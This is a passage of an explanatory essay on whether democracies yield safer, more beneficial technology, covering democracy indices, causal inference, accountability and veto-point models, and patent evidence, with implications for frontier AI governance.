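# Do democracies produce safer and more beneficial technology, and what does the answer mean for governing advanced AI?

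## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Political scientists and economists have argued for decades over whether democracies do better than other states at practical tasks of government, such as feeding people and keeping them alive. Part of that argument is about whether new machines, drugs and industrial processes turn out safer and more useful when people can criticize and vote out the governments that oversee their makers. In the 2020s, the idea that democracies produce safer and more useful technology became a common premise in debates about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

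Condoleezza Rice, a former US Secretary of State, made the claim on a July 2024 panel, transcribed as the Aspen Security Forum's *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* (2024). She asked her audience to imagine that Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union had built the nuclear bomb first. She argued that if AI goes wrong in a democracy, investigative reporters, congressional hearings and whistleblowers will expose the fault, and that this will not happen in Beijing. In the same answer, she urged the US government not to slow developers down with regulation. Her argument therefore relies on faults being exposed and leaves open what anyone would do about them afterwards.

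Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues for a broader version of the claim in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It says that the political systems in which the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules for developing and using it, and that those rules will help determine how safe the technology is and whose interests it serves. Anthropic concludes that developers in democracies should stay ahead of developers in China, which are also its commercial competitors.

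Not everyone accepts the premise. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, likened Anthropic's view to religious doctrine, held with more confidence than the facts support. In 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP held *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a hearing on why American AI must lead. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of the discussion there assumed its conclusion and didn't explain how democracy would produce the good result. Both complaints are fair. The claim's supporters have mostly not tested it, though that doesn't show it is false.

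### Four claims in one

Testing it is hard partly because "better technology" bundles together at least four separate claims.

1. Democracies invent more. Azeem Azhar, who founded the newsletter Exponential View, gave the AI version in GZERO Media's *How democracies nurture the growth of artificial intelligence*: researchers who don't know which questions are forbidden, and who face heavy penalties for guessing wrong, will explore less. Rice likewise expected the Chinese leadership's control over what goes into models to hold back Chinese AI.
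2. Democracies have fewer accidents, or less deadly ones. The "or" matters, because a country can have many small accidents and few deaths. Any fair count also has to allow for exposure: a country with no reactors has no reactor accidents.
3. Democracies spread the benefits more widely and use technology less for repression. Anthropic's concern is mainly with repression, which has always needed human enforcers and which AI might free from that need.
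4. Democracies correct mistakes sooner. What counts here is the time between the first evidence of harm and a change in the design or the rules. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, concedes an obvious limit: Congress can take several years to act, and AI can change enormously in that time.

Each of these can be true without the others. A country that invents more may also have more accidents because it tries more untested things. A government can bring the internet to every village and then use it to monitor the people who live there. An autocracy might notice a fault late but then fix it very quickly. For example, in education, Maya Tudor, a political scientist at Oxford, surveyed the evidence on what democracy delivers and found that democracies reliably provide more years of schooling but not reliably better schooling. One explanation she reports is that parents can see whether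 there is a school but find it much harder to judge whether it teaches well. If that is right, elections improve what voters can observe, and a finding about one outcome is weak evidence about another.

### Popper and Sen

The claim about correcting mistakes goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in exile during the Second World War. Popper asked how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule. He valued democracy chiefly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed. He saw every policy as a guess with unintended consequences, which the people who suffer them are often the first to notice. A ruler who silences complaint therefore also cuts off information about what has failed. For this reason, Popper preferred reform in small steps, each open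 to criticism and reversal, to grand plans that require concentrated power and leave nobody free to report that the plan isn't working. He didn't support his argument with statistics, but economists have since tested a version of it on data about innovation.

The economist Amartya Sen supplied the best-known case. From the early 1980s, and most fully in *Development as Freedom* (1999), he argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Famines kill the poor and spare rulers, so a ruler who faces neither voters nor newspapers suffers little if one happens. A free press also informs the government. During China's famine of 1958–61, which killed tens of millions, local officials had inflated their harvest reports so badly that the government believed it held some 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. India, independent since 1947 and with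 a free press, had no famine on that scale. But Sen and Jean Drèze pointed out in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that Indian democracy still tolerated everyday undernourishment, and that India's ordinary death rate was enough above China's to cause more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. Newspapers and opposition parties react to sudden, visible disasters, so they may do less about a technology whose harm, like that of chronic hunger, is slow and hard to see.

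### What counts as a democracy

A democracy is a state whose citizens can choose and remove their rulers in free and competitive elections. A liberal democracy also has independent courts, a free press and legal limits on the government. An autocracy is any state that is not a democracy, such as a one-party state, an absolute monarchy or a junta. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Thirty-one of the democracies were liberal, according to the Pew Research Center's summary of the same data.

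Statistical work needs something finer than two boxes, so researchers use a democracy index, a score of how democratic a country is in a given year. The most detailed comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, describe how it works. V-Dem's electoral index has five components, each running from 0 to 1: elected officials (E), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S), and freedom of expression with alternative sources of information (X). The formula is

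electoral index = ½ × (E × C × A × S × X) + ½ × (E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

The first half of the index multiplies the components, so a single very low value makes the whole product low. The second half averages them, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A hypothetical country that scores a perfect 1 on everything except clean elections, where it scores 0.2, would have a product of 0.2 and a weighted average of 0.8. Its index would be 0.5, roughly the level above which scholars tend to call a country an electoral democracy in a minimal sense. Changing the weights would make little difference to the rankings, because the alternative formulas that the V-Dem team tried correlate with this one at between 0.94 and 0.99.

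The liberal index combines the electoral score, P, with a liberal component, L, which averages equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive:

liberal index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

The team chose the exponent so that a country with 0.5 on elections and the maximum of 1 on liberal protections would score 0.5 overall.

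Most of the underlying data is expert judgement. About 85% of the raters are academics, and about two thirds are nationals or residents of the country they rate. Typically five or more experts rate each indicator, according to V-Dem's release statement for the 2026 data. They also rate hypothetical countries, which helps a statistical model separate strict raters from lenient ones. Our World in Data's *The ‘Varieties of Democracy’ data* reports that the one bias the project found was that experts tend to rate their own country more strictly. Every score has an uncertainty range, and V-Dem advises users to trust a difference between two scores when their ranges don't overlap.

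Polity, an older index maintained by the US-based Center for Systemic Peace, runs from −10 to +10, with +6 as the threshold for a democracy. UCF Libraries' *The Polity Project* lists six component measures, which cover how a country selects its executive, what constrains that executive, and how open political competition is. None measures suffrage separately. Switzerland barred women from voting in national elections until 1971, which lowers its score for those years on V-Dem's index but not on Polity's. The released Polity data end in 2018.

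V-Dem and Polity agree well enough for most countries in most years, but they differ sharply on the United States in 2025. The disagreement is awkward because much of the AI debate takes American democracy for granted. V-Dem's liberal score for the country fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a year, the largest one-year drop since 1789, and its electoral score fell from 0.84 to 0.74. By these scores, the country is still a democracy but no longer a liberal one. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, set the country's score at 0 from January 2025 and declared that it no longer considered the United States a democracy. Both organizations still regard American elections as competitive, but they disagree about the executive, whose authority Polity's coders now class as unlimited. That judgement directly affects Polity's single score, whereas V-Dem counts formal checks on the executive only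 in its liberal index. V-Dem also re-scores election-specific indicators only in election years, which limits how far its electoral index can fall between elections.

### From correlation to cause

Even if democracies have better technology by some measure, democracy may not be the reason. Governments don't adopt democracy at random, as Tudor notes, and no scholar can rule out every hidden factor behind a correlation.

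Income is the most obvious possible confounder, a third factor that affects both democracy and technological outcomes and can make them correlate even when neither causes the other. Denmark, Sweden and Norway head V-Dem's liberal ranking, and they are also rich enough to pay for safety equipment and research laboratories. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is another possible confounder. A state with honest, well-trained inspectors may have safe factories whether or not it holds elections.

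Causation can also run in the other direction. According to Tudor, most people already had access to primary schooling in three quarters of the countries that have democratised, so some of the link between democracy and education runs from education to democracy. The same problem is more serious for technology. If surveillance helps a ruler find and jail opposition organisers, then technological repression keeps the country autocratic, and a researcher who assumes that autocracy produced the repression has at best a partial explanation.

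The natural remedy for confounding by income is to compare countries with similar incomes, but this can hide part of democracy's effect, because democracy may itself raise income. *Case for Democracy* (Lundstedt, Wiebrecht and colleagues, 2023), a V-Dem report that argues openly for democracy's benefits, cites an estimate that countries that democratise have about 20% higher GDP per capita after 25 years than those that remain autocracies. If democratisation cut deaths in industrial accidents by 10%, and 6 percentage points of that fall came from the country growing richer and buying better machines, a researcher who controlled for current income would find a fall of only about 4%. One who ignored income would find the full 10%, plus any safety the country owed to having been rich beforehand. Controlling for income before the transition is a reasonable compromise, though it needs good data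 from those years.

Much of the cross-country literature relies on some form of one equation:

outcome = country effect + year effect + b × democracy + controls + error

The country effect is a constant for each country that captures everything about it that does not change, such as its geography. The year effect is the same for all countries in a given year and captures changes they share, such as a safer aircraft design coming onto the world market. Controls are measured factors that do change, such as income, and the error is whatever remains. This method, called fixed effects, compares each country with itself over time.

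The coefficient b is the average difference in the outcome associated with a one-unit rise in democracy, after accounting for the other terms. Suppose country A democratises and its accident deaths fall from 10 to 7 per million people, while country B stays autocratic and its deaths fall from 12 to 11. The country effects remove the difference that existed from the start, when B was more dangerous, and the year effect removes the fall of 1 that both countries shared. This leaves a further fall of 2 in country A, so b is −2 if democracy is scored as 0 or 1.

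The size of a one-unit increase in democracy depends on the scale. One unit on V-Dem's scale is the full distance from the least to the most democratic score possible, while one unit on Polity's is one step out of twenty. Tudor's manuscript reports a finding that a one-unit increase in a country's democratic history lowers infant mortality by nineteen deaths per thousand births, but it does not explain the unit, so a reader cannot tell whether the effect is enormous or modest.

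Even a well-estimated b may not be a causal effect. Fixed effects remove only what stays constant within a country, so if a country reforms its civil service in the year of its first free election, b includes the effect of the reform as well as the effect of democracy. Fixed effects alone also don't correct for reverse causation. When democracy is a yes-or-no variable, b is an average only over countries that switched, such as Portugal and South Korea. The People's Republic of China has always been an autocracy, so it contributes nothing directly to b.

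### When accidents go unreported

These tests all depend on accurate counts of outcomes, and accident counts are often unreliable. For example, suppose a democracy has 100 accidents in a year and its authorities report 95% of them, while an autocracy has 150 and its authorities report half. The records would show 95 accidents in the democracy and 75 in the autocracy, so the autocracy would look safer even though it had 50% more accidents.

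This is reporting bias, and fixed effects don't remove it, because openness tends to change at the same time as the regime. If the same autocracy democratises, its accidents might fall from 150 to 120 while the share reported rises from 50% to 95%. Recorded accidents would then rise from 75 to 114, and judging by b, democracy would appear to make a country more dangerous.

Governments can distort good news as well. Cuba reports a lower infant mortality rate than the United States. But Tudor notes that Cuba's ratio of late fetal deaths to newborn deaths is nearly double that of the next-highest country surveyed, which is what we would expect if doctors were recording some newborn deaths as stillbirths. Researchers also describe political pressure on Cuban physicians to keep the infant mortality rate low.

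The democracy score is less exposed to this kind of concealment. Coppedge and colleagues observe that a secretive regime can hide the true value of its economic output but cannot hide whether an election took place. The outcome data are therefore usually the weak point. Researchers can reduce the problem by counting only large disasters, which foreigners and survivors are likely to notice, but they then have far fewer cases and learn nothing about the small failures that precede large ones.

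## How accountability and compromise could make technology safer, and how they could fail

A correlation between democracy and safer technology would be more convincing if someone could explain how democracy makes technology safer. Some explanations rest on accountability, the power of others to find out what a decision-maker did and penalize them for it. Others rest on compromise, changing a decision to win the consent of groups that could otherwise block it. Both kinds of explanation are plausible, but accountability and compromise can each fail even where elections are free.

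### Rulers and the people they depend on

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives an influential account of why accountability should improve policy. Its selectorate theory assumes that every leader wants to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is a large share of the voters. In a one-party state or a junta, the selectorate may be the party's members or the senior officers, and the winning coalition may be a few dozen people.

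A leader can spend on private goods, which go only to chosen supporters, or on public goods, which benefit everyone. Suppose a ruler has a budget of 100. She can split it equally among W key supporters, or spend it all on a safety measure, such as dam inspections, that is worth 0.5 to each person in the country. Each supporter would get 100/W in cash, so supporters prefer the safety measure only when W exceeds 200. With 20 key supporters, each would get 5, ten times what the inspections are worth to them. The ruler will therefore skip the inspections, even if ten million inhabitants would together have gained 5 million. With five million key supporters, each would get only 0.00002, so a ruler who is no kinder or wiser would fund the inspections.

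The same logic applies to the spread of useful technology. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates, who found that many African governments bought crops from farmers, usually below world market prices, and then provided them with cheap loans, fertilizer, seed and irrigation. Higher prices would have benefited every farmer, but governments could direct subsidies to the farmers they favoured.

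The theory also suggests why some rulers survive their own disasters. In the model, a supporter who defects to a challenger has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition, where S is the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 20 supporters out of 100,000 eligible officials, a defector has a 1 in 5,000 chance of keeping his privileges. In a two-party democracy where half the voters make a winning coalition, the chance is 1 in 2. The officials will therefore stay loyal through failures that would get an elected leader voted out.

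Accountability to voters works best for hazards that threaten everyone. If a chemical plant endangers only a valley of 10,000 people in a country of ten million, an elected leader can usually win without their votes.

The statistical support is weaker than it first seemed. The four researchers tested the theory in a book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), on outcomes from economic growth to life expectancy. Clarke and Stone (2008) re-ran the main tests in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*. Coalition size and democracy correlate at about 0.8 in these data, and an ordinary regression estimates the effect of each from only the variation they don't share. The book's method attributed all the shared variation to coalition size, which biases that coefficient exactly as much as leaving democracy out of the regression. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 28 of 70 coefficients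 lost statistical significance, and another five changed sign while remaining significant. In the book's estimate, life expectancy was nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, a difference Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too large.

The theory's creators accepted the criticism of their method but still maintain that coalition size, the number of supporters a leader needs, predicts the provision of public goods. The dispute is mostly about which part of democracy produces these benefits. They may come from courts, newspapers or habits of government rather than from coalition size. If so, a country that holds elections without those things shouldn't expect the same benefits.

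### What voters reward

In the example of the dams, supporters notice the inspections and value them correctly, but real voters may do neither. To test this, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results in US counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated government spending on relief after a disaster from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and plans for earthquakes. Their regressions include fixed effects for county and year.

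Voters rewarded relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points there for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The researchers found no significant effect of preparedness spending on votes, though they estimate that each $1 of it prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government still spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness. The researchers estimate that spending $1 more per person on preparedness, about $291 million in total, would have left the country some $4 billion better off. They acknowledge that this assumes the extra money would do as much good as the average dollar spent, when the government has probably already funded the most urgent projects.

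Healy and Malhotra found little support for the usual version of the explanation that voters are short-sighted. Spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as spending over three years. Preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term did no better than others, and neither did large ones. Who got the money did seem to matter. Direct payments to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris did not. This counts against selectorate theory, which predicts that handouts are a poor way for a leader who needs tens of millions of supporters to keep them.

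Living with danger doesn't seem to change people's minds either. Americans in fire-prone parts of northern California or on hurricane coasts are no more willing to back spending on preparedness than Americans who face little risk. A catastrophe can change people's minds for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

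How far this applies to technology is uncertain. Voters may find it easier to blame a government for failing to prevent a factory explosion than a flood, because the factory has an owner and an inspector who can be held responsible. Governments also sometimes invest in prevention that voters can see. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government invested heavily in airport security, perhaps too heavily. Healy and Malhotra also studied Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters in partnership with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the governing Democrats' vote share was 1.9% higher in counties that took part than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this.

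Most safety work on technology is hard for voters to notice. When an engineer prevents an explosion, they can't see that it would have happened without her. If voters treat technology as they treat floods, electoral accountability should do more to make governments respond after the first accident than to prevent it.

### Exposing hidden hazards

Voters can't punish a failure they never hear about. In a liberal democracy, many people can gain from exposing failures, and they don't need permission from the government or each other. A reporter gets a story, an opposition politician gets an issue to campaign on, and a lawyer for an injured customer may win damages and can make a company hand over its internal documents.

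Several independent investigators can be much more likely than one to find a hidden defect. Suppose a single official inspectorate has a 30% chance of finding the defect in a given year. If three investigators each have that chance, and their successes are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But false alarms also accumulate. If each investigator independently has a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a safe product, about 14% of safe products will face at least one unfounded accusation.

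There is some evidence that publicity changes what politicians do. Healy and Malhotra cite research by Tim Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that politicians in India respond more aggressively to crises where the media are more active.

Autocrats have reasons to close these channels that have nothing to do with technology. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, point out that free information and free assembly help people organize a revolt. A leader who faces one can suppress these freedoms or try to appease people with more public goods, and the choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. For instance, a ruler who relies on oil income can silence people whose work a ruler dependent on taxes would need. Hazards may stay hidden as a side effect, because a censor who stops newspapers from covering strikes at a chemical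 works will probably also stop them from covering its leaks.

But secrecy and technical complexity also defeat investigators in democracies. The figure of 66% holds only if each investigator has a separate way to find the truth. If all three depend on files that a company or a defence ministry controls, their chances fall together, and drop to zero if the files are withheld. Elected governments classify documents and courts protect trade secrets, often for good reasons. New Zealand's government kept its national risk assessment classified, and critics attacked the assessment harshly when it was finally published, which suggests that they could have helped earlier. The American oil company ExxonMobil had accurate projections by the early 1980s of how much fossil fuels would heat the planet. It then spread claims that contradicted them and lobbied against climate legislation, in a country with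 a free press and powerful courts.

Even public access to files may not be enough. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, stresses that people can usually extract only part of the relevant information from data, and that doing so takes time and effort. A reporter can photograph a polluted river without training, but she may need months and an expert's help to judge whether a reactor's control system is safe, and most of the experts may work for the company that built it. The harder a technology is to understand, the more people depend on insiders who are willing to speak, and the less they gain from the formal right to know.

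### Vetoes and second opinions

Democracies also divide power among people who must agree before a proposal can take effect. Each point where a person or body can stop the proposal is called a veto point. A US federal bill normally needs approval from the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, and a court may later strike down the resulting law.

Whether this helps depends on what kind of mistake does more damage. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the trade-off in a simple model. In Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, reviewers examine proposed projects, and every reviewer sometimes rejects a good one or accepts a bad one. In what they call a hierarchy, two reviewers must both approve. In a polyarchy, either can approve alone. If one reviewer accepts a project with probability p, then

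chance that both accept = p²

chance that at least one accepts = 1 − (1 − p)²

Suppose two reviewers judge projects independently, and each accepts a good project 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If both must approve, 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones go ahead. If one approval is enough, 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones do. Switching between the rules reduces one kind of error and increases the other, without making the reviewers any better at judging projects.

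The table applies several rules to 100 proposals, half of them good. Each good project that goes ahead brings a gain of 1. Each bad one brings a loss of 1 in the fourth column and 10 in the last.

| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Net result if a bad project loses 1 | Net result if a bad project loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | +25.0 | −110.0 |
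| Either of two | 96% | 51% | +22.5 | −207.0 |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | +27.5 | −13.0 |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | +34.0 | −63.2 |
| All of three | 51.2% | 2.7% | +24.3 | +12.1 |

When mistakes do little harm, a majority vote of three does best, and it makes fewer of both kinds of error than a single reviewer. When mistakes are ten times as harmful, only a unanimous panel of three yields a net benefit, although it rejects nearly half of the good projects. This is the best argument for vetoes over dangerous technology. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) later studied how much agreement a committee should require when reviews cost something, in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, and also found that the answer depends on the circumstances.

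With two reviewers, the choice of rule matters only when they disagree. They will split over 16 good proposals and 21 bad ones out of the 100. If a good proposal gains as much as a bad one loses, the two-veto rule is better because it rejects every disputed proposal. If 60 of the 100 were good, the reviewers would split over about 19 good proposals and 17 bad ones, and it would be better to let either reviewer approve a proposal. A society with mostly sound ideas should therefore worry more about blocking good ideas than about approving bad ones.

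Sah and Stiglitz wrote about firms and bureaus and explicitly set aside the link between economic decentralization and democracy, so applying their model to legislatures takes some care. A liberal democracy with a market economy uses both rules. An inventor rejected by one investor can try another, as in a polyarchy, but a bill fails if the Senate rejects it, as in a hierarchy. Such a country may therefore be good at trying new technologies but slow to ban them.

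That combination matters because vetoes also block safety laws. In many countries, a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so requiring more reviewers to agree means fewer dangerous medicines. Most other products can go on sale unless someone passes a law against them. If two bodies must agree before the state can ban a product, and each independently tolerates a dangerous one 30% of the time, it stays on the market 51% of the time. With three bodies, the figure rises to 66%. Sah and Stiglitz state more generally that a system in which a project goes ahead unless both reviewers veto it is equivalent to one in which either can approve it. Veto points therefore make technology safer when the law requires permission in advance, but can make it more dangerous when the law doesn't.

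The table also overstates what extra vetoes achieve. It treats reviewers' standards as fixed, but a reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the project again has less reason to be strict. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own standards, those in the two-veto system chose more lenient ones. In the example they solved in full, this was enough to reverse a result, so that the system in which either reviewer could approve did better when most projects were bad. The reviewers' errors may also be related. If both rely on the developer's own test results, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their verdicts are always identical, two vetoes are no better than one.

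Unlike the reviewers in the model, who can only say yes or no, politicians can amend a proposal. An objector often knows something that a bill's sponsor doesn't, such as which workers a new machine would injure, and a change that wins her vote may improve the bill. But she may only want an exemption. A bill to inspect ten chemical plants might pass only after its sponsor agrees to leave out the largest, which may need inspection most. Legislators bargaining over AI bills face the same choice between a weaker law and none. Compromise reliably produces decisions that every veto holder can accept, but whether those decisions are safer depends on who holds the vetoes.

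### Fewer triumphs and fewer disasters

Even if democracies made no better decisions on average, they might avoid the worst ones. The economist Gary Becker made this argument about economic growth in a blog post, *Democracy or Autocracy* (Becker 2010). An autocrat with a good idea can act on it without waiting for a legislature or a court. Deng Xiaoping opened Chinese farming to private incentives in the late 1970s, and output rose dramatically. An autocrat with a terrible idea can act just as freely, as Mao did with the Great Leap Forward. Democracies restrain both kinds of leader. Becker thought it far from established that democracies grow faster on average, but clearer that their results vary less. He also judged that bad outcomes tend to do more harm than good outcomes do good, so less variation would be an advantage in itself.

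Dividing decisions among independent bodies makes the national result vary less. Suppose one ruler makes a choice for the whole country that turns out either 10 better or 10 worse than average, with equal probability. The standard deviation of the national result is 10. If 25 agencies or companies instead each make such a choice independently for one twenty-fifth of the country, the average stays the same but the standard deviation falls to 10/√25, or 2. In a related result, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) show in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* that the quality of managers varies more over time where the power to appoint them is more centralized, partly because a highly capable person at the top has a large influence on who else gets appointed.

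Growth records since 1800 support Becker's claim. Autocracies account for most of the worst economic performances and suffer short-term crises more often. Their growth also varies more, both from one country to another and from year to year within each country. The evidence on average growth is much less settled.

However, the relevant distinction may be between governments that can make credible commitments and those that can't, rather than between democracies and autocracies. In the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's *Personalist Penalty*, the political scientist Scott Gehlbach argues that this ability matters most for economic performance. Institutions help some autocracies make such commitments, but a dictator who rules personally can't sustain them. Mexico grew under the long rule of a single party, the PRI, while Zaire collapsed under Mobutu's personal rule. If Gehlbach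 is right, a well-organized autocracy could avoid some of the disasters we would expect from comparing the averages for democracies and autocracies.

Another objection is that variation can be good. *Revised Growth Claim*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, restates the argument that countries with the highest growth rates will eventually dominate the total. If two countries of equal size each grow by 2% a year, their combined economy will be about 7 times its original size after a century. If one grows by 4% instead and the other doesn't grow at all, it will be about 26 times its original size, with nearly all of it in the country that grew.

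This reasoning applies better to invention than to safety. A vaccine invented in one country can help everyone, and a country that invents nothing does its neighbours little harm. But success elsewhere can't undo the harm from a release of radiation or a dangerous pathogen, so Becker's preference for small swings makes more sense for such hazards. Studies of deaths in disasters are still more direct evidence about safety than growth records are, because economic crises differ from industrial accidents.

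### Capture, short horizons and people without a vote

Some weaknesses affect all of these mechanisms. The most familiar is capture, in which a regulator or legislature serves the industry it should control. This can happen even when voters are sensible. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies 20 million and save ten million people 30 each. The total benefit would be 300 million and the total cost 100 million. Each company would still have reason to spend up to 20 million to defeat the rule, while a citizen with 30 at stake would have little reason to spend an afternoon reading about it. The companies will hire lawyers, fund campaigns, and also supply much of the technical evidence, because they know the product best.

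Capture can undermine a system of vetoes without changing its formal rules. In the Sah and Stiglitz example, if one of the two reviewers approves everything the industry submits, the share of bad projects that get through rises from 9% to 30%, as if there were only one reviewer. The result is worse where products are legal until two bodies agree to ban them, because one captured body can keep every dangerous product legal indefinitely.

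Autocracies have this failing too. The ministry that owns a factory may also inspect it, and a ruler with a small winning coalition has a strong incentive to let her supporters profit from skipped precautions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observe that defence contractors profit from government contracts everywhere, but that how much they gain privately depends on whether the government invites public bids or picks its cronies. Democracies have better means of exposing such favours, but their industries can also gain influence by paying for election campaigns, which an industry in a one-party state doesn't need to do.

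Elected politicians also have limited time in office. Suppose a safety measure costs 100 today and would prevent an accident that has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cause 1,000 in damage. The measure is worth 20 a year on average. A leader who thinks only about a four-year term will count benefits of 80 and reject it. One who expects to govern for 20 years will count 400, before any discount for delay, and accept it. A secure autocrat might therefore plan better than an elected president. But an autocrat who fears a coup next year will count only 20, and one whose supporters have no other leader to back may not suffer much politically if the accident happens.

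It's also unclear how much of the neglect of prevention comes from short terms. About half of the $15 return that Healy and Malhotra attribute to each dollar of preparedness arrives within a single election cycle. Citizens' assemblies bring together ordinary people, chosen to resemble the population, who hear from experts and then deliberate for some time. The assemblies on climate change in European Union countries recommended measures that were generally much stricter than their governments' policies, especially on regulation. Their members didn't have to win an election or raise the taxes, so this is weak evidence about what voters would accept. But it suggests that part of the problem is that people have little time and information when they vote, which longer terms of office wouldn't fix.

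Accountability to voters offers little protection against harm that crosses borders, because the people harmed abroad can't vote. In selectorate theory, a nation consists of its residents, and a leader cares about the rest of the world only as much as her supporters do. Suppose a precaution would cost a country $1 per resident and prevent $0.60 of damage per resident at home and the same total amount abroad. The benefits would exceed the cost by 20%, but self-interested voters would reject the precaution, even if every citizen could vote. Foreigners do benefit when a measure that protects voters also protects them, as when an airline abroad buys a safer aircraft, but a company may also export a product that it can no longer sell at home. Autocracies have the same weakness, so it isn't a reason to prefer them.

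People who aren't born yet have even less influence, since they can't protest, sue or retaliate. Their interests depend entirely on how far present voters look beyond their own. Voters sometimes do, as in 2006, when Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, most of it for levees in the Central Valley. The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County and 56% in Orange County, where few people would benefit directly. But experts had called those levees a ticking time bomb before Hurricane Katrina, and large-scale action came only after Katrina flooded New Orleans.

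## Evidence on invention, growth and health

Accountability and compromise may or may not improve technology, so only data can show how democracies do on average. Researchers have far more data on invention, income and health than on the safety of machines. They usually measure invention by counting patents, which give inventors a temporary legal right to stop others from copying their work.

### Do democracies invent more?

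Democracies score higher on innovation. An LSE blog post compared 117 countries in 2021, leaving out the poorest and controlling for the size of each economy, and found materially lower innovation scores among non-democracies. It's harder to tell whether becoming a democracy makes a country more inventive.

Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) tested Popper's argument in *Does democracy cause innovation?* by comparing changes in countries that democratised with changes in countries that didn't, using data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. They measured innovation by the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, and how original they were. Democracies produced more innovation than autocracies, but democratisation had no direct positive effect on any of these measures.

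Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, found instead that democracy promotes innovation, which they measured by patent and trademark applications in 132 countries between 1980 and 2017. Their method, the generalized method of moments (GMM), treats a country's past innovation as one cause of its current innovation, which makes sense because laboratories and skills take years to build. It also uses earlier values of the variables to reduce reverse causality. This works only if those earlier values have no separate influence on current innovation, which is hard to verify.

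In *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?*, Seo and Lee (2024) objected that Gao and colleagues used a statistical model that isn't designed for counts, and that Wang and colleagues included patent applications by foreigners, who often file in a country only to protect their sales there. If a German company patents a pump in Brazil, for example, the pump counts as a Brazilian invention. National patent offices also apply different standards.

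Seo and Lee therefore preferred to count the patents that the US patent office granted to each of 101 countries from 1997 to 2018. They concluded that democracy promotes innovation, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how they estimated it. The table converts their coefficients for a yes-or-no measure of democracy into percentages. Poisson regression is designed for counts and, unlike a regression on logarithms, can include countries with no patents.

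| Method | Patents counted | Democracies compared with autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on logarithms | US patents | 90% more |
| Poisson regression | US patents | 47% more |
| Poisson regression with fixed effects | US patents | 6% more |
| Poisson regression with fixed effects | Residents' applications at home | 75% more |
| GMM | US patents | 9% fewer in the same year, 7% more with a one-year lag |

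The advantage falls from 47% to 6% when the method compares each country only with itself over time. Gao and colleagues found much the same. The 6% figure may be less certain than it looks. Its standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, is about a seventeenth of the one for the 47% figure, even though comparing countries only with themselves normally makes estimates less precise.

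The GMM result gives little support to the claim either. The immediate loss is larger than the gain after a year, which Seo and Lee emphasize, so the two coefficients add up to slightly less than zero. With Polity scores, the sum is slightly more than zero. With a third democracy index, neither coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Seo and Lee also found large differences among democracies. In their estimates, democracy is associated with more patents only where protection of private property scores about 80 or more out of 100. Democracies with majority-rule elections did better than those with proportional representation. This contradicts the prediction of an earlier study of Latin America that proportional systems would do better because more parties can veto policy changes, which keeps patent rules stable.

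### Information and academic freedom

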